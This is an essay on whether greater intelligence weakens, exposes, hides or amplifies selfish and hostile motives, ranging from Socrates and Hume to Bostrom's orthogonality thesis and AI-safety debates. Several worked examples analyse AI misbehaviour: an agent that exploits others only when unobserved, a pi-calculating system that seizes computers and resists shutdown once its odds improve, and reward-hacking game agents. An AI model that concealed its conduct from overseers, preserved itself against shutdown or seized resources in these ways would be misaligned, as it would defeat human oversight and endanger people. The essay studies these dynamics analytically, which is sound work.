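# Whether greater intelligence reveals or removes selfish and hostile motives

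## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Whether greater intelligence reveals or removes selfish and hostile motives is a question about how an agent's abilities relate to what it wants. Moral philosophers have long discussed it. Socrates held that nobody does wrong knowingly, so a person who understood enough would also be good. Psychologists encounter the question when they compare intelligence with callousness or deceit, and economists when they observe how people divide money. AI safety researchers, who study how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, ask the same question about machines because a system that became kinder as it became more capable would need much less supervision than one that did not.

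Intelligence here means the ability to understand the world and reach one's goals, whatever they are. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses the word in a similar sense, for skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. If the definition also required an intelligent agent to want sensible things, it would decide the question in advance. The narrower definition leaves open whether Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true. That thesis claims that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.

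The question has four possible answers. Suppose a man likes to win other people's money at cards, and over some years he becomes much more intelligent. Greater intelligence might weaken the motive, because he comes to understand what the losses do to the other players and stops wanting their money. It might expose the motive, if he was always willing to cheat but only now works out how, and his friends discover this about him. It might help him hide the motive, if he learns to cheat only against strangers and to lose convincingly at home. Or it might leave the motive unchanged and make him better at serving it, by cheating or by any other profitable means, including a legal one such as opening a casino.

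If the motive weakens, the man wants something different. Exposure, concealment and greater effectiveness leave the motive unchanged but affect what he does with it and what other people see, so two or three of them can be true of the same man at once. Intelligence could also change the motive for the worse, if a clever person argued himself out of sympathies he used to have.

### Ability, motive and behaviour

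An agent's ability is what it would succeed in doing if it tried. A locksmith is able to open his neighbour's front door, even if he has no wish to. A motive is what an agent wants for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. One woman visits her rich aunt because she enjoys the aunt's company, while another visits to stay in the will. Behaviour is what an agent does, and it can be the same even when motives differ. Both women may visit every Sunday with flowers.

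A selfish agent gives the welfare of others little or no weight, while a hostile agent wants others to fare badly and may give something up to make that happen. People confuse selfishness and hostility in conversation, but the two lead to very different conduct when everyone could gain.

Research on AI systems also distinguishes ability from behaviour. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) separates a model's capabilities, meaning what it would usually succeed at if it tried, from its propensities, meaning its behavioural tendencies. A model may be able to explain how to make a biological weapon but have no tendency to do so. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures four propensities, including risk aversion and a willingness to make claims beyond one's knowledge, and finds that they lead to predictable differences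 in performance between systems with similar capabilities. But a propensity is still a fact about behaviour, so the two nieces have the same propensity to visit even if their motives differ.

Moral competence and moral motivation also need careful definitions. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) give each a working definition based on three survey questions. For competence, they ask how well an agent knows moral norms, how well it can predict when its actions will turn out morally good or bad, and how well it can explain why an action was right or wrong. For motivation, they ask how concerned it is to avoid harm, how motivated it is to help others, and how much it cares about fairness. Their example is kicking a dog. An agent needs understanding to know that the kick will hurt, that the dog does not want it and that most people condemn it. Feeling for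 the dog and wanting to spare it go beyond this understanding.

An estate agent who knows which clause will ruin the tenant, and could explain why hiding it is wrong, has moral competence whether or not he points the clause out. A shopkeeper who runs after a customer to return her forgotten change has moral motivation, even if he can't say what principle he acted on. Moral competence is mostly knowledge and prediction, so it probably tends to rise with intelligence. The dispute is over whether moral motivation also rises with intelligence. Myers and Everett cite work on people with psychopathy, some of whom understand moral norms quite well but feel no pull to follow them. Competence can even serve hostility, as when a bully uses his understanding of what hurts people to choose what to say.

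### A worked example

A small constructed example shows how fixed motives can look as if they had changed. An agent has to decide how to treat a business partner. It values each outcome at

own payoff + *w* × the partner's payoff

where *w* is the weight it gives the partner's welfare. At *w* = 1 the partner counts for as much as the agent itself, and at *w* = 0 the partner does not count at all. If *w* is negative, the agent will pay to make the partner worse off. The formula is a standard one: Qi, Vul and Powell (2025), in *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios*, use it to measure how much people care about one another, writing λ where this example has *w*.

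The agent can Share the takings, Keep them, Exploit the partner by running up debts in his name, or Build a new venture that profits them both. Here is what each option is worth to a caring agent, a mostly selfish one and a hostile one.

| Option (own payoff, partner's payoff) | Caring, *w* = 0.8 | Mostly selfish, *w* = 0.2 | Hostile, *w* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share (5, 5) | 9 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Keep (5.5, 0) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
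| Exploit (9, −5) | 5 | 8 | 11.5 |
| Build (10, 10) | 18 | 12 | 5 |

In this example, an agent's ability is the number of options it can see. A weak agent sees only Share and Keep. A stronger one has also worked out how to Exploit, and the strongest sees all four options. Each agent takes the best option it can see.

| Options in view | Caring | Mostly selfish | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share, Keep | Share | Share | Keep |
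| Share, Keep, Exploit | Share | Exploit | Exploit |
| All four | Build | Build | Exploit |

The mostly selfish agent shares when weak, exploits when stronger and builds when strongest, though *w* stays at 0.2 throughout. Someone who saw only the first change would conclude that intelligence had revealed the agent's true character, while someone who saw only the second would conclude that it had removed the agent's selfishness. The caring agent shares at the first two levels and builds at the third. The hostile agent keeps at the first level and exploits at the other two, because it values a venture that enriches its partner less than one that ruins him.

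Share beats Keep when 5 + 5*w* is more than 5.5, which means *w* above 0.1. Once an agent sees Exploit, it goes on sharing only if 5 + 5*w* is more than 9 − 5*w*, which means *w* above 0.4. Build beats Exploit when 10 + 10*w* is more than 9 − 5*w*, which means *w* above about −0.07. Even a perfectly selfish or slightly spiteful agent therefore builds, so building, the most admirable conduct in the example, is also the weakest evidence that an agent cares about others.

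Qi and colleagues point out that a single choice only puts a bound on how much someone weighs another person's welfare. If Alice can have $5 for herself or $10 for Bob, her choice shows only whether her weight on Bob's welfare is above or below 0.5. Refusing someone a coat on a cold night fits anything from valuing one's own warmth slightly more than theirs to wanting them to be cold. Qi and colleagues instead use a slider with a continuous range of payoffs, on which each position corresponds to one weight. In an experiment with 76 participants, the weight people gave a named victim of the 2023 Maui wildfires correlated at about 0.45 with how much of $2 they then gave to a relief fund. The same experiments also found that people dislike unequal outcomes, which the simple formula leaves out, and that they give more weight to those close to them than to acquaintances, so a person has no single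 *w* for everybody.

The example's outcome depends on including Build and on the order in which the agent discovers its options. Without Build, the mostly selfish agent would go on exploiting however clever it became. Something like Build can arise when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly and each can punish the other later, but it isn't guaranteed. If the mostly selfish agent had found Build before Exploit, it would have gone from sharing to building and stayed there, without ever giving anyone reason to doubt it.

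To model concealment, suppose that the agent also loses 3 if somebody is watching when it exploits. For the mostly selfish agent, exploiting while watched is then worth 8 − 3 = 5, less than the 6 it gets from sharing. If it cannot tell when it is being watched, it shares as long as it thinks the chance of being watched is above two in three. A smarter agent that can tell will exploit only when nobody is watching, so observers never see it exploit.

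### What would tell the answers apart

A real change of motive is a change in *w*. Raising *w* from 0.2 to 0.8 would make an agent that sees the same three options share instead of exploit. This suggests testing the claim that intelligence weakens bad motives by making the agent more able, while holding fixed the options it sees, the payoffs and the chance of detection, and checking whether it treats others better. In the example, one would do this by removing Build from the strongest agent's options. The caring agent would then fall back to Share, while the mostly selfish one would return to Exploit because its good conduct had depended on the venture.

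The most informative test of exposure is to show a weak agent an option it had missed. If it takes the option at once, the motive was there before the ability was. Concealment predicts that agents behave differently when they are observed and when they are not, and that the difference is larger in abler agents. But an abler agent may also be better at recognising when the absence of observers is staged, so finding no difference is weaker evidence against concealment. If intelligence only makes an agent more effective, the agent should treat others well only as long as doing so serves its goals, and it should get more of what it already wanted. Bostrom's remark that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the true instrumental reasons for its actions fits this answer, and it applies to both Build and Exploit.

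All these tests assume that the observer knows which options the agent sees and that the agent chooses sensibly among them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that some such assumption is unavoidable. They split an agent into a reward function, which is what it wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. For any pattern of behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. An agent that exploits at every opportunity may therefore be hostile and competent, or benevolent but so bad at planning that it gets every choice backwards. More observation does not help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

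Preferring the simpler explanation does not help either. The backwards saint is about as simple to describe as the competent villain, and absurd accounts, such as an agent that wants nothing and merely acts, are simpler than any reasonable one. It is still possible to judge motives. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which means that they share assumptions beyond what they have seen. But anyone who infers a motive from conduct has relied on a view about the agent's ability, and ought to state that view.

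The assumption that *w* stays the same when the options change is also less safe for people than the example suggests. In a dictator game, one person divides money with another who has no say. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, added the option to take money from the other player. Both players had $5, and the dictator had $5 more. When dictators could only give, 17 of 24 gave something (71%). When they could also take $1, 16 of 46 gave something (35%), and when they could take up to $5, 5 of 50 gave something (10%).

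A fixed weight cannot produce this drop, although it resembles the mostly selfish agent discovering Exploit. A dollar given in this game costs the giver exactly a dollar, so by the formula anyone who gives has a *w* of at least 1 and would gain nothing by taking. List argues that the established models of fairness cannot produce the drop either. He offers an explanation he calls speculative, that the new option changes the norm, so that giving nothing, the meanest choice when players can only give, becomes fairly decent when they could also take the other player's money.

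The effect has held up reasonably well. Abraham and Krčál (2026), in *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, found that the share of dictators who gave fell from 64% to 42% when taking became possible, a borderline result in a small sample (*p* = 0.057). They also cite a 2013 replication in which the share fell from 74% to 34%. When recipients had chosen to enter the game, it fell only from 50% to 43%, though the data did not establish that the two drops differed. A new option may change what a person feels obliged to do as well as what she can do, so an experimenter who shows a weak agent how to exploit others may alter the motives she meant to measure.

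An agent may also have no steady motive. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether capable AI models fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal at all. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size varied across experiments, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent. A single harmful act by such a system may be an accident, so we need a pattern across many trials to justify assigning it a *w*.

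### The kinds of evidence

Philosophical arguments bear on what is possible, such as whether an agent could understand morality completely and not care about it. Correlations between test scores and personality traits show which qualities go together across people, but not what would happen to one person who became more intelligent. Cases in which injury, illness or treatment changes only ability or only character come closer to showing that, but usually involve few patients. Economic games fix the options and payoffs, but their stakes are small and their settings artificial. With AI systems, researchers can run the same test on models of different ability, though these models also differ in training. A model's descriptions of itself are weaker evidence than its behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that answers to short hypothetical scenarios are a poor guide to how the same model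 behaves as an agent with tools, files and a stream of messages, though they concede that the question is still open. Studies of the people who judge an agent's character provide evidence about how far to trust anyone's impression of a clever agent.

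## Philosophical arguments on whether understanding changes what an agent wants

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody who knows what is best does something worse because pleasure got the better of him, though most people think this happens all the time. He assumes that good is the same as pleasure and bad the same as pain. On that assumption, someone who gives in to pleasure accepts a large amount of bad in return for a small amount of good, which nobody would do if he saw both amounts correctly. He must therefore have measured them wrongly, because a pleasure close at hand looks larger than a distant one, just as a nearby object does. Socrates concludes that people who act badly are ignorant of what they are choosing, and that a skill of measuring pleasures and pains would correct this.

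An intelligent agent presumably measures better, so on this view it should go wrong less often. But the argument concerns only the agent's own pleasures and pains, so even if it works, it shows only that nobody knowingly makes his own life worse. A thief who correctly works out that he will profit and never be caught has made no error of measurement. To show that the thief is mistaken, Socrates needs another claim, which he defends in the *Gorgias*, that doing injustice is worse for a person than suffering it. A thief who came to believe this would stop stealing, but for his own sake. The weight he gives to other people's welfare, *w* in the formula from the worked example, could still be zero.

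Aristotle objected in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people plainly do act against their better judgement. He also distinguished cleverness from practical wisdom. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has, which is praiseworthy if the goal is noble and villainous if it is bad. Practical wisdom combines cleverness with the right goal, which comes from good character. People acquire good character by practice, as harpists learn by playing the harp. Cleverness in this sense is close to what intelligence means here, so more of it would make a villain more effective. But Aristotle did not think character and understanding were wholly separate. He held that vice distorts a person's view of which goals are worth pursuing, so a clever villain still lacks some understanding.

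Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that reason can show people what is true and what causes what, but cannot move them to act unless they already have some passion. On this view, reason favours neither selfishness nor kindness. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger, or to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger some slight uneasiness.

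Hume allowed that reason can correct a passion that rests on a false belief. Suppose a man hates his neighbour for poisoning his dog, then learns that the dog ate something rotten in the woods. His hatred will probably fade. Much human hostility may rest on similar mistakes. On Hume's view, greater understanding could remove that hostility, but not a hatred that depends on no belief.

Kant opened the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* by claiming that only a good will is good without qualification. He wrote that talents such as understanding, wit and judgement become very harmful when the will that uses them is bad, and that a cool head makes a scoundrel more dangerous. Hume could have agreed with this much, but Kant also argued that the moral law binds every rational being and that reason can move a person to act without help from any inclination. He says that even the worst scoundrel,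 if he is used to reasoning, wishes he were a better man when he sees an example of honesty. For a Kantian, whether intelligence improves an agent therefore depends on whether "intelligence" means only the scoundrel's talents or also the reason that makes him wish he were better.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like the talents a scoundrel can have. He writes that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He asks the reader to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each point represents a logically possible agent. One such agent is brilliant and wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

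Bostrom says that "more or less" any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal, which allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal or the processing power for that goal to guide its decisions. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also notes that a logically possible combination may be hard to build. An engineer might know how to make a machine intelligent but not how to give it a goal of her choosing.

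Bostrom makes his claim about intelligence rather than rationality because some philosophers count good sense as part of being "rational". He uses an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He knows the agony will hurt, and when Tuesday comes he minds it as much as anyone would. Parfit thought the man irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, since the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning.

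Hume's theory supports the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis does not need it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, as a smoker's craving may outweigh the pull of his belief that he should stop. An agent might also become very intelligent without ever forming the motivating beliefs. Or engineers might build a machine so unlike a person that it had nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires, and it might pursue any goal they gave it. Bostrom adds that even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be a superb planner but lack whatever faculty one needs to grasp them.

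These qualifications make the thesis hard to refute, partly because they make it modest. If someone describes an insight that would make an agent good, a defender can reply that the capacity for that insight isn't part of intelligence. The reply is fair given Bostrom's aim of predicting what powerful systems will do, because skill at planning is enough to make a system powerful. But it leaves open whether an agent with the fuller understanding that people call wisdom would want better things.

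### Harm without hostility

The orthogonality thesis alone does not imply harm, since an agent that wants to count sand might do so without harming anyone. The prediction of harm also depends on Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence. It holds that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An agent that wants to calculate the decimals of pi has a use for each of these, since it will calculate more decimals if it continues to exist, keeps that goal and has more computers.

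The agent treats people as a source of materials and as a possible threat, since they might switch it off. It has no wish to hurt anybody. It gives other people's welfare no weight, which makes it selfish under the definition used here, but it is not selfish in the usual sense, because it gives its own welfare no weight either and would destroy itself if that somehow produced more decimals. It causes harm because it is indifferent to people and has a use for things they need.

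A constructed example shows how greater ability could bring out the harm. Suppose that a system calculates pi on computers that people maintain, and that it will produce 1 unit of decimals over its lifetime if it goes on cooperating. If it seized the world's computers it would produce 1,000 units, and if it tried and failed, its owners would shut it down and it would produce none. Let *p* be its chance of success. If it values each decimal equally, it prefers to try when

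1,000 × *p* > 1

or in other words when *p* is above one in a thousand. A weak system with a one in a million chance cooperates, perhaps for years. A more capable system with a one in a hundred chance makes the attempt, although its goal is the same. This matches Bostrom's warning that such an agent might serve people faithfully as long as doing so was the best way to get decimals, and turn on them as soon as it wasn't.

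The result depends heavily on the system valuing every decimal equally. If it cared less about each extra decimal, so that 1,000 units were worth only twice as much to it as 1 unit, it would need a better than even chance of success. Bostrom suggests that even an agent with limited goals can want a lot of resources. He imagines one that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there are 32, because each check makes it slightly more certain. But he says this holds only if checking has no relevant downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do.

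Instrumental convergence has exceptions too. An agent that can rely on good advice may not need to become more intelligent. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Agents that lack efficient technology or face equally strong rivals may also find that gathering more resources isn't worthwhile.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tested the thesis with decision theory by asking what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He found that such an agent would tend to make choices that leave less to chance and to keep its present desires. The second finding supports Bostrom's claim about goal preservation. In the pi example, a dislike of leaving things to chance could count for or against seizing the computers, because seizing them is a gamble but so is depending on owners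 who might switch the agent off.

### Three routes from intelligence to benevolence

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three reasons an intelligent agent might treat people well. It might benefit from doing so, acquire a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that for a highly intelligent AI system, each of these was either insufficient or unlikely to come about unless the system's designers deliberately arranged for it.

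Treating people well for the benefits is the most familiar of the three. A restaurant owner who depends on regular customers has good reason not to serve them bad fish. But in *Benevolence*, a 2012 wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, JoshuaFox points out that this reason lasts only while the parties have roughly equal power. An AI system much more intelligent than people would have little to gain from their rewards or fear from their punishments.

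A disposition could outlast the circumstances that made it useful. If a merchant's partners can tell whether he is honest or only behaves honestly while they watch, he does better by really becoming honest, and he then stays honest when he finds a wallet in an empty street. Bostrom accepts that an agent might change its own final goals for this reason, making promise-keeping one of them so that others will deal with it.

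This works only if others can check what the agent really wants and the agent still needs their trust when it makes the change. If they can't check, the agent gains as much by pretending to change, and if it no longer needs their trust, it gains nothing by doing either. A disposition to keep promises to trading partners is also narrower than benevolence, because it doesn't protect anyone who has nothing to trade.

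Valuing human welfare for its own sake would be the most reliable of the three. People sometimes cooperate at first for the rewards and later come to care about others for their own sake, a change that JoshuaFox attributes to Kant's account of moral development. The entry gives a reason to doubt that a powerful AI system would change in the same way: replacing its final goals would usually make it less likely to achieve its current ones. Most replies to the critics of orthogonality use the same reasoning.

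In a talk that year, Fox also argued that most possible goals are bad for people, according to Lincoln Cannon's *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010). The atoms of the universe could be arranged in countless ways, and humans can survive in very few of them, so an agent with a complicated goal chosen at random would probably want an arrangement in which we couldn't survive. But nobody proposes to choose goals at random, and the argument doesn't show how reliably engineers could give an agent one of the few goals that are safe for people.

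Cannon, a writer who agrees with Fox that designers should not count on benevolence to emerge by itself, disputed several steps in Fox's argument. Fox had used people's treatment of horses to show how little the powerful owe to the weak, and Cannon answered that the animal rights movement is growing. The answer has some force because horses cannot reward or punish anyone for joining a campaign, so the campaigners cannot be acting in the hope of a return from horses. But the campaigners were already capable of sympathy before they thought about horses, and one can't assume that of a machine.

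Cannon also asked whether an agent would deserve to be called superintelligent if it pursued victory at chess so hard that it destroyed the conditions for playing. It probably wouldn't, but chess requires a board and an opponent, and the opponent doesn't have to be human. Avoiding self-defeat gives the agent a reason to protect whatever its goal depends on, which may not include human welfare.

### Whether an agent would reconsider its goals

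The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon published a different objection in the journal *Ratio* in 2022, and Cannon introduced it to LessWrong readers in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. The paper reconstructs the argument that AI poses an existential risk (a risk to humanity's survival) from two premises. The first is that artificial superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human, is possible and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. Together they are supposed to show that such a system could have a goal incompatible with our existence.

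Müller and Cannon reply that the word "intelligence" changes its meaning between the two premises. A system that escapes human control needs general intelligence, which includes all the cognitive abilities that people have. The orthogonality thesis concerns only skill at reaching given goals. If one uses the general sense throughout, they argue, the orthogonality thesis is false:

1. A superintelligence has every cognitive ability that humans have, to a higher degree.
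2. Humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, and can change them.
3. Anyone good at asking this would see that turning the universe into paperclips is not a worthwhile goal.
4. Therefore a superintelligence would not single-mindedly make paperclips.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that a superintelligence would have no motive to change its goals. He accepts that it could probably reconsider them, and that it might even answer moral questions better than any human. But an agent that wants to make paperclips would judge it a bad plan to stop wanting them, because fewer would then be made. In a summary for general readers, Dung compares this to a player who wants his football team to win. The player has a reason not to change that goal, since he might end up playing for the opposing team.

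This reply assumes that agents revise their goals only to serve the goals they already have. Dung says his reply holds if defenders of orthogonality are right that nothing can motivate a superintelligence unless it contributes to its existing goals. That assumption is close to Hume's view of reason, and a Kantian would reject it. Bostrom's example of overriding desires is a fallback that does not rely on Hume. Even if seeing that paperclips are worthless gave the agent some inclination to stop, a strong enough desire for paperclips could outweigh it. So an intelligent agent with a terrible goal remains possible, although we learn less from this about how such agents would usually turn out.

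Dung considers the objection that people regularly reflect on their final goals and change them. He replies that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This reply isn't convincing, because people also want many other things for their own sake, such as their children's happiness. Hunger strikers also show that people can refuse to act on the desire to eat because of a conclusion about justice, even though they still feel hungry.

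Dung's other answer is that people and machines may differ, because training may fix a machine's goals independently of its reasoning. This is more plausible, but it is a claim about how engineers build particular systems, so it cannot show that understanding never changes an intelligent agent's goals.

An agent's goals can change even if it has no reason to change them. Bostrom gives the example of a person who decides to have a child without especially liking children, and who predicts that he will come to love this one for its own sake. Some people become parents without predicting this and come to love their children anyway. Learning about other people's lives could change what an agent cares about in the same way, even if it gave the agent no reason to change.

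An agent that foresaw a change in its goals could try to prevent it if it had enough control over its own mind. The argument from goal preservation therefore applies best to an agent that already has settled goals, knows what they are and can protect them. It applies poorly to a child or to an AI system still in training, since training alters the system whether or not the system would choose to be altered. By the time an agent can protect its goals, the learning that made it intelligent may already have shaped them, for better or worse.

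Even an agent that acts only to achieve its present goals may have reasons to replace them. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality*, argue that an advanced AI system might rewrite its own goals to become better at cooperating and bargaining. This weakens the assumption that goals stay fixed, but it doesn't show that the new goals would be kinder. A negotiator can gain trust by really wanting to keep his word, or concessions by really wanting to carry out his threats. Which change helps him more depends on the people he deals with.

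### Whether moral learning comes with general learning

Peter Railton, in a 2020 essay that Dung discusses, offers a reason to expect good conduct from intelligent systems without claiming that it is guaranteed. Railton suggests that the same development may underlie two capacities: responding properly to evidence and responding properly to what matters morally. A child who learns to notice what causes what in the world also learns what makes her brother cry. The argument runs roughly like this:

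1. Full development of the capacity to respond to evidence and full development of the capacity to respond to moral considerations have a common root.
2. A system with high general intelligence has fully developed the capacity to respond to evidence.
3. Therefore it has probably developed the capacity to respond to moral considerations too, and nobody could easily remove this without damaging its intelligence.

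Railton draws some of his evidence from cognitive deficits in people with psychopathy. If he is right, intelligent agents that are indifferent to others would be possible but unusual, like people who speak a language fluently but cannot understand it when they hear it.

Dung replies, as he did to Müller and Cannon, that moral understanding is different from moral motivation. Whether this reply works depends on what Railton means by responding to moral considerations. If he means only detecting them, Dung is right that this gives no protection, since a confidence trickster quickly spots loneliness and uses it to choose his victims. But if Railton means that noticing someone's distress and being moved by it develop together, the distinction does not refute him, because logically distinct traits can still be correlated, as height and weight are.

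Dung offers some evidence from machine learning to help decide between them. In reinforcement learning, engineers train a system by giving it numerical rewards, and the system adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. Engineers can choose almost any reward. They have trained very capable systems to maximise video game scores, and some of these systems found ways to collect points without playing the game properly, for instance by going round in circles indefinitely. In these cases, at least, considerable skill did not stop a system from pursuing a pointless reward.

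Dung himself acknowledges most of the limits of this evidence. A video game is a narrow task, and it is unclear whether engineers could teach a system to solve a wide range of difficult real-world problems no matter which reward they chose. If only certain rewards work, a generally capable system can come to want only certain things. Dung must also assume that a system's goal is whatever its reward measures. He defends this by treating a goal as no more than a pattern in behaviour, but a system that circles for points may have only a habit that earned points in training. A system's final goals are also harder to identify if engineers train it in another way, such as by having it imitate examples.

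Dung says that anyone who wants to undermine the orthogonality thesis must show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. That standard is right for showing that an intelligent agent with bad goals is impossible, but it is too high for Railton's argument, which would succeed if learning usually led to some concern for others, even if engineers could prevent this.

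### Moral truth and the amoralist

An argument that the mathematician Olle Häggström set out in 2018 aims at the stronger conclusion that a superintelligence must be moral. Dung presents it as a combination of three views, each of which has respectable support among philosophers:

1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
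3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism).
4. Therefore a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it morally ought to do.

Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65% of the specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. In the same group, 41% favoured moral internalism and 45% favoured the opposite view, externalism. If opinions on realism and internalism were independent, about 27% of these specialists would accept both premises of the argument. The true share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists seem more likely than others to be externalists.

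Even if moral truths can be known, a more intelligent agent may not discover them. A mathematician can usually find a mistake by following a proof, but it isn't clear that moral mistakes can be found in the same way. Two people might start from different moral convictions, carefully remove every inconsistency, and still disagree widely, with perhaps only one of them right. Greater intelligence would help both of them to be consistent, but it might not help the mistaken one find the error.

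Many internalists hold a weaker view than the argument requires. They say that moral judgement motivates a person if she is psychologically normal, or practically rational, or meets some other condition that an artificial mind might not meet. Many also allow that other considerations can defeat the motivation. A pi-calculating system that had a slight motivation not to kill people would be consistent with internalism, but it might still kill them to calculate more digits.

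Dung's main reply grants strong internalism and turns to the amoralist, someone who understands moral theory well, gives excellent advice and may even be a professor of ethics, but has no inclination to do what he says people ought to do. Externalists take him as proof that moral judgement can exist without motivation. Strong internalists agree that such a person could exist, but deny that he sincerely judges anything to be wrong. They say that when he calls killing wrong, he means something like "what other people call wrong", or that he may lack the concept altogether, like someone who has learned from reviews which films to call moving but has never been moved by one.

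Dung points out that this makes internalism a view about when to describe someone as making a moral judgement. It cannot be used to predict what an intelligent machine will do. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everybody into paperclips, the internalist concludes that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

An internalist could still answer that such a machine lacks something humans have, and so is not superintelligent. Dung replies that it lacks motivation, which has nothing to do with its intelligence. This disagreement returns to the dispute between Aristotle and Hume. If Aristotle is right, the amoral professor fails to see something about the people he harms that a better mind might see, whereas if Hume is right, he already sees everything there is to see and does not care.

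Dung's argument is stronger for predicting behaviour, because a machine could be dangerous with or without the missing insight. But the dispute affects what would count as evidence. If real moral understanding includes being moved to act on it, then passing an ethics exam does not establish that a system has it, since the amoral professor would pass too. We would first have to see how the system acts when acting well requires giving up something it wants, and by then the claim that understanding produces good motives would no longer help predict its behaviour.

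### Possible agents and likely agents

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents are possible, so it could be true even if nearly every intelligent agent that ever existed were kind. Bostrom also suggests that a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare, but that is a separate claim about engineering, and the thesis is not evidence for it.

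In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agrees that there could be a superintelligence that cared only about paperclips, just as there are brilliant people who care mostly about heroin. But he thinks this is unlikely, because it usually takes effort to separate intelligence from goals so completely. He believes at most in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", rather than in the full orthogonality of intelligence and goals.

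Aaronson doesn't say how large the angle is, but his joke can be made exact. Statisticians can picture two characteristics as arrows, with the correlation equal to the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose that intelligence and goodness of character could both be measured and that both followed a bell curve. About one agent in 740 would then be at least three standard deviations above average in intelligence. The table shows how many agents at the three-standard-deviation level would have a worse than average character.

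| Angle | Correlation | Highly intelligent agents with worse than average character |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 50% |
| 80° | 0.17 | 30% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 4% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.1% |

At 60 degrees, intelligence is evidence of good character, but about one in 24 of these very intelligent agents would still have a bad one. That rate might be acceptable when hiring an accountant, since other people can check the books, but it would be alarming in a system that nobody could check or stop. The figures also depend on the same pattern holding at every level of intelligence and in every kind of mind. A correlation among people might come from something they share, such as growing up in families, and would then be weak evidence about machines.

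Aaronson rejects what he calls the practical version of orthogonality mainly because it would force him to give up his belief that education has, on the whole, improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He credits education with widening our sympathies and helping to end slavery and emancipate women. If learning only made people better at getting what they already want, he argues, we should want people with bad values to remain ignorant. He thinks a machine could master all of moral philosophy in order to deceive us and never use it to question its own purpose, but that this would be far from trivial.

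Some of those who replied to Aaronson doubted that education makes people more ethical. One commenter on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a LessWrong post that took up his objection, had never supposed that college had this effect on students and thought the idea worth testing. The same commenter attributed many failures of cooperation to stupidity as well as malice. This would explain some of the progress Aaronson describes without any change in people's motives. People who understand a situation better may find the arrangement that suits everyone, as the selfish agent does when it discovers Build in the worked example.

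*Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* offers a similar explanation of why people have come to grant moral standing to more and more groups. It attributes this more to practical calculations of benefits and drawbacks than to increasingly principled altruism. If that is right, humans could not be sure of keeping their moral standing with more capable agents, because it would depend on how burdensome those agents found dealing with us.

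Aaronson also cites the Second World War, when many of the finest scientists opposed the Nazis. But many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their posts under a law of April 1933, so their departure is weak evidence that intelligence gave them moral insight.

Even if education improves people, it might not improve an arbitrary mind, so this need not conflict with orthogonality. Schools teach values along with facts, and they teach children who can already feel sympathy. Learning that a slave grieves for her children as other parents do can lead them to sympathize with her too. Hume could accept all of this. An agent with no sympathy would learn the same fact and not care, and might use it to profit from the slave trade.

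Aaronson's argument is stronger for AI systems than for arbitrary minds, because engineers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, much of it by people who cared about one another. He suggests that one could describe ChatGPT's goal as being friendly and helpful, predicting the next piece of text, both, or neither. Future systems might likewise have partial or changeable goals. He thinks that if the pursuit of wisdom were among them, it would rule out killing people for the iron in their blood.

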